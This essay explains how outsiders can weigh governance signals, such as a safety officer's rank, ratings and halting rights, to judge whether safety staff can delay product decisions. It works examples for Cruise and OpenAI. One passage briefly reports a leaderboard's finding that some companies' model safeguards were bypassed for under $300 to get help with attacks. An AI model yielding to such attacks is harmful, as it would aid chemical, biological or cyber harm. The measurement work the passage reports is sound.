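A correlation between a signal and good outcomes can be turned into a likelihood ratio. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Among companies with above-average outcomes, the share that also have an above-average signal is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If a signal's correlation with safety outcomes is 0.2, 56% of companies with above-average outcomes show the signal, compared with 44% of companies with below-average outcomes. The likelihood ratio is 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.3, so seeing the signal raises a 50% chance that a company has above-average outcomes to only 56%. A correlation of 0.4, which would be impressive in this kind of research, gives a ratio of 1.7 and raises that chance from 50% to 63%.

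A signal with strong statistical support can therefore be weak evidence about a single company. These effects may also be larger or smaller in technology companies, whose worst accidents are rarer and less familiar than bad loans or contaminated food. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, because the reasons for it don't depend on banking. For example, a low-ranking risk officer is easy to ignore in a technology company too.

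### Ratings of AI companies

Outsiders who don't want to collect the signals themselves can consult a rating. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the indicators cover governance and accountability.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
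| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's comments are more useful than its grades for learning who makes decisions. The Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a breached risk threshold to a decision about release. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

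The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied mostly on public information and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. A low grade may therefore partly reflect a lack of disclosure. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the published grades are averages, so readers cannot see where the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers considered nothing after 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to it.

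The Future of Life Institute does not report testing whether companies with better grades later have fewer or less serious incidents. Such a test would be difficult with nine companies, especially since the more open ones also report more of their incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rather than grading governance. In tests of four companies' models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's each failed for under $300.

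The two companies whose safeguards held also had the two best grades in the AI Safety Index. But with only four companies, that would happen one time in six even if the two ratings were unrelated. The leaderboard also did not separate Google from xAI, although their governance grades are far apart. Strong safeguards show that a company did good technical work on one product, not that its safety staff could have delayed the launch.

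### A ranking of the signals

The table ranks the signals from most to least informative. The ranking depends mainly on how much a company indifferent to safety would have to give up to produce each signal, and then on the evidence that the signal is associated with better outcomes. The ranking is a judgment, since no single study has compared all these signals.

| Signal | Cost to fake | Evidence | Ease of checking |
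|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff stopped something profitable before outsiders applied pressure | High | Individual cases | The stop is often visible, but who asked for it usually isn't |
| Leaders often settle conflicts between safety and schedule in favour of safety | High | Army units and many workplace studies | Hard without inside access |
| Someone outside management can enforce a right to halt a product | High | Individual cases | Easy if the terms are public |
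| Employees who object get an answer on the merits and keep their jobs | Fairly high | Individual cases | Hard, because outsiders mostly hear of failures |
| The safety officer has high rank and pay | Moderate | 72 banks over 16 years | Easy at some listed companies, hard elsewhere |
| Employees make many internal reports and managers act on them | Moderate | Over 1,000 companies, but on fines and lawsuits | Hard unless the company publishes figures |
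| The chief executive's pay depends little on stock options | Moderate | 386 chief executives, measured by recalls | Easy at listed companies |
| The safety officer reports to the board | Low to moderate | 13 banks | Often hard |
| A board committee on safety meets often | Low to moderate | 85 banks | Meeting counts are sometimes public |
| The company has a good grade from a rating organisation | Low to moderate | Untested against outcomes | Very easy |
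| The company has a safety framework or a safety committee | Low | Having a risk committee did not help banks | Very easy |
| The company says that safety comes first | Almost none | The Index's reviewers found such statements unreliable | Very easy |

The signals that are easiest to check are mostly among the weakest, so an outsider with only an hour will mostly collect weak evidence. Having a lot of it should not make them much more confident. With more time, it is usually better to investigate one disputed decision than to collect five more policies.

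As with board safety committees, a missing safety framework can be more informative than a published one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, so having one does little to distinguish them. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not, which means they had skipped an easy step that these competitors have taken.

### Cruise before and after the crash

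For example, an outsider could have combined these signals to assess Cruise on 1 October 2023, the day before the crash in San Francisco. The outsider would have asked whether someone who argued for safety could delay or stop something Cruise's executives wanted, and started with a 50% probability that they could.

Five facts about Cruise were public that day. The company said safety came first. In April it had recalled the software in 300 cars after one hit the back of a city bus. In August it had halved its driverless fleet in San Francisco at the request of California's DMV, after a collision with a fire engine. That same month it had won permission to charge for driverless rides at all hours, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials. It had a vice president for safety but no permanent chief safety officer.

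The likelihood ratios below are illustrative. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and one below 1 counts against it. The "generous" and "harsh" columns show the ratios that two reasonable people who disagree about Cruise might choose.

| Evidence | Best guess | Generous | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said safety came first | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Recalled its software after the bus crash | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
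| Halved the fleet when the DMV asked | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Had no permanent chief safety officer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expanded over city officials' objections | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Estimate on 1 October 2023 | 44% | 63% | 23% |
| Safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Two executives refused, and apparently nobody below them could have done it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
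| Three failures to disclose the dragging, taken together | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Estimate after the investigation | 13% | 56% | 1% |

The best-guess values for the five public items multiply to about 0.78. Starting from 50%, that gives odds of 0.78 to 1, or a 44% chance, so the whole public record barely changed the estimate. The recall and the smaller fleet are weak evidence of restraint because Cruise had already fixed the software when it announced the recall, and the DMV could have suspended its permit if it had refused to cut the fleet.

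Quinn Emanuel's investigation added evidence about one real conflict. Staff raised the question of grounding the fleet, which is slightly encouraging because people who expect to be ignored often don't bother. The refusal to ground it matters much more, but its ratio is not close to zero because a careful chief executive might also have kept the cars running that day. The crash itself isn't in the table because another driver caused the first collision.

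### Why related signals count for less

The investigation found three failures to disclose the dragging: Cruise didn't correct what it had told reporters, its staff didn't describe the dragging when they briefed officials, and it left the dragging out of its first federal accident report. All three could have had the same cause, for instance that Cruise's leaders treated the crash mainly as a publicity problem, so giving each failure its own ratio and multiplying them could overstate the evidence.

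Suppose leaders have a 40% chance of taking that attitude at a company where safety has real weight, and an 80% chance at one where it doesn't. Each failure has a 90% chance of happening if they take it and a 10% chance if they don't. Once the attitude is known, the failures are independent of each other.

The chance of any one failure is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 at the first kind of company, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the second. The ratio for one failure is 0.42 / 0.74, or 0.57. Multiplying three of these ratios together gives 0.18.

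The correct calculation uses the chance of seeing all three failures together:

(0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³) / (0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.50.

The three failures together are barely stronger evidence than one, because a single failure already makes the publicity-minded attitude likely and the other two mostly confirm it. Treating them as independent would have lowered the final estimate for Cruise from 13% to 5%.

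The refusal to ground the fleet may have had the same cause as the disclosure failures, since Kyle Vogt took part in both that decision and the discussion about the press. An outsider who thinks so should give the disclosure failures even less weight. Leaving them out entirely gives an estimate of 23%. The 2024 federal penalties add almost nothing to any of these figures, because they were for the same omissions.

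An outsider can first group signals that probably came from the same person, event or outside demand, and then assign each group one ratio. For example, a new committee, a new safety officer and a new policy that a company announces in the week after an accident are one group.

### How far the answer moves

An outsider's initial estimate affects the final one as much as most of the evidence does. Someone who started by giving the claim a 25% chance would be at 21% on 1 October and 5% after the investigation. Someone who started at 75% would be at 70% and then 31%.

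Changing only the ratio for the refusal, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the final estimate from 13% to 23%. Changing only the ratio for Cruise's statement about safety, from 1.05 to 1.0, lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. It would therefore be worth considerable effort for an outsider to find out whether Vogt had ever agreed to ground the fleet before, but not worth looking for another speech about safety.

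The range in the last row is wide, from 1% to 56%, but the estimate would reach either end only if every ratio erred in the same direction. All three columns show that the investigation should have lowered the outsider's confidence in Cruise, and that conclusion is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### OpenAI in December 2026

The public has seen more of OpenAI's safety decisions than of any other AI company's. The claim to assess is the same as for Cruise, and the ratios are again illustrative.

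| Evidence | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | State attorneys general can object if OpenAI breaks the terms, so managers can't quietly withdraw the right | The committee depends on managers for information, and outsiders don't know whether it has ever halted anything | 1.5 or 1.0 |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training in September 2026 | It gave up a planned launch and a training run, and cited specific faults | It acted under heavy criticism after the Hugging Face attack, and sold a successor within two months | 3.0 or 1.3 |
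| Executives reportedly answered a warning about poor monitoring by citing the launch schedule | The account is second-hand, and OpenAI has since built a better monitoring system | The warning concerned a real gap, and OpenAI fixed it only after an attack | 0.8 or 0.4 |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | Any company may enforce confidentiality, and OpenAI kept working with METR | OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke, and colleagues may now keep quiet | 0.9 or 0.5 |

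The favourable ratios raise an even chance to 76%, and the unfavourable ones lower it to 21%. The cancellation and the pause share a row because both followed the same summer of incidents and criticism.

Several other facts hardly change either figure. OpenAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C, but the Future of Life Institute also ranked it first for assessing risks. Safety researchers resigned publicly in February 2026, but *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, which suggests the cause wasn't specific to OpenAI. The company first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, but *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the US government had asked it to, so the limited release is weak evidence about OpenAI's own staff.

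The two readings conflict less if outsiders consider each kind of decision separately. The strongest favourable evidence concerns public releases, where OpenAI has held back a model after poor test results and a board committee has the right to do the same. The worst evidence concerns testing inside the company before July 2026, when OpenAI seems to have put speed ahead of a warning. The Future of Life Institute had already urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely.

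It is therefore more likely than not that safety staff at OpenAI can now delay a public release when they have test results to support them. Whether they can slow down internal work is much less certain, because the strongest evidence for it comes from a few months of unusual scrutiny. The most useful evidence OpenAI could easily publish about their influence on releases is a record of who proposed cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and who argued for releasing it. To judge their influence on internal work, outsiders would need evidence that a safety objection delayed an internal test when nobody outside was watching.
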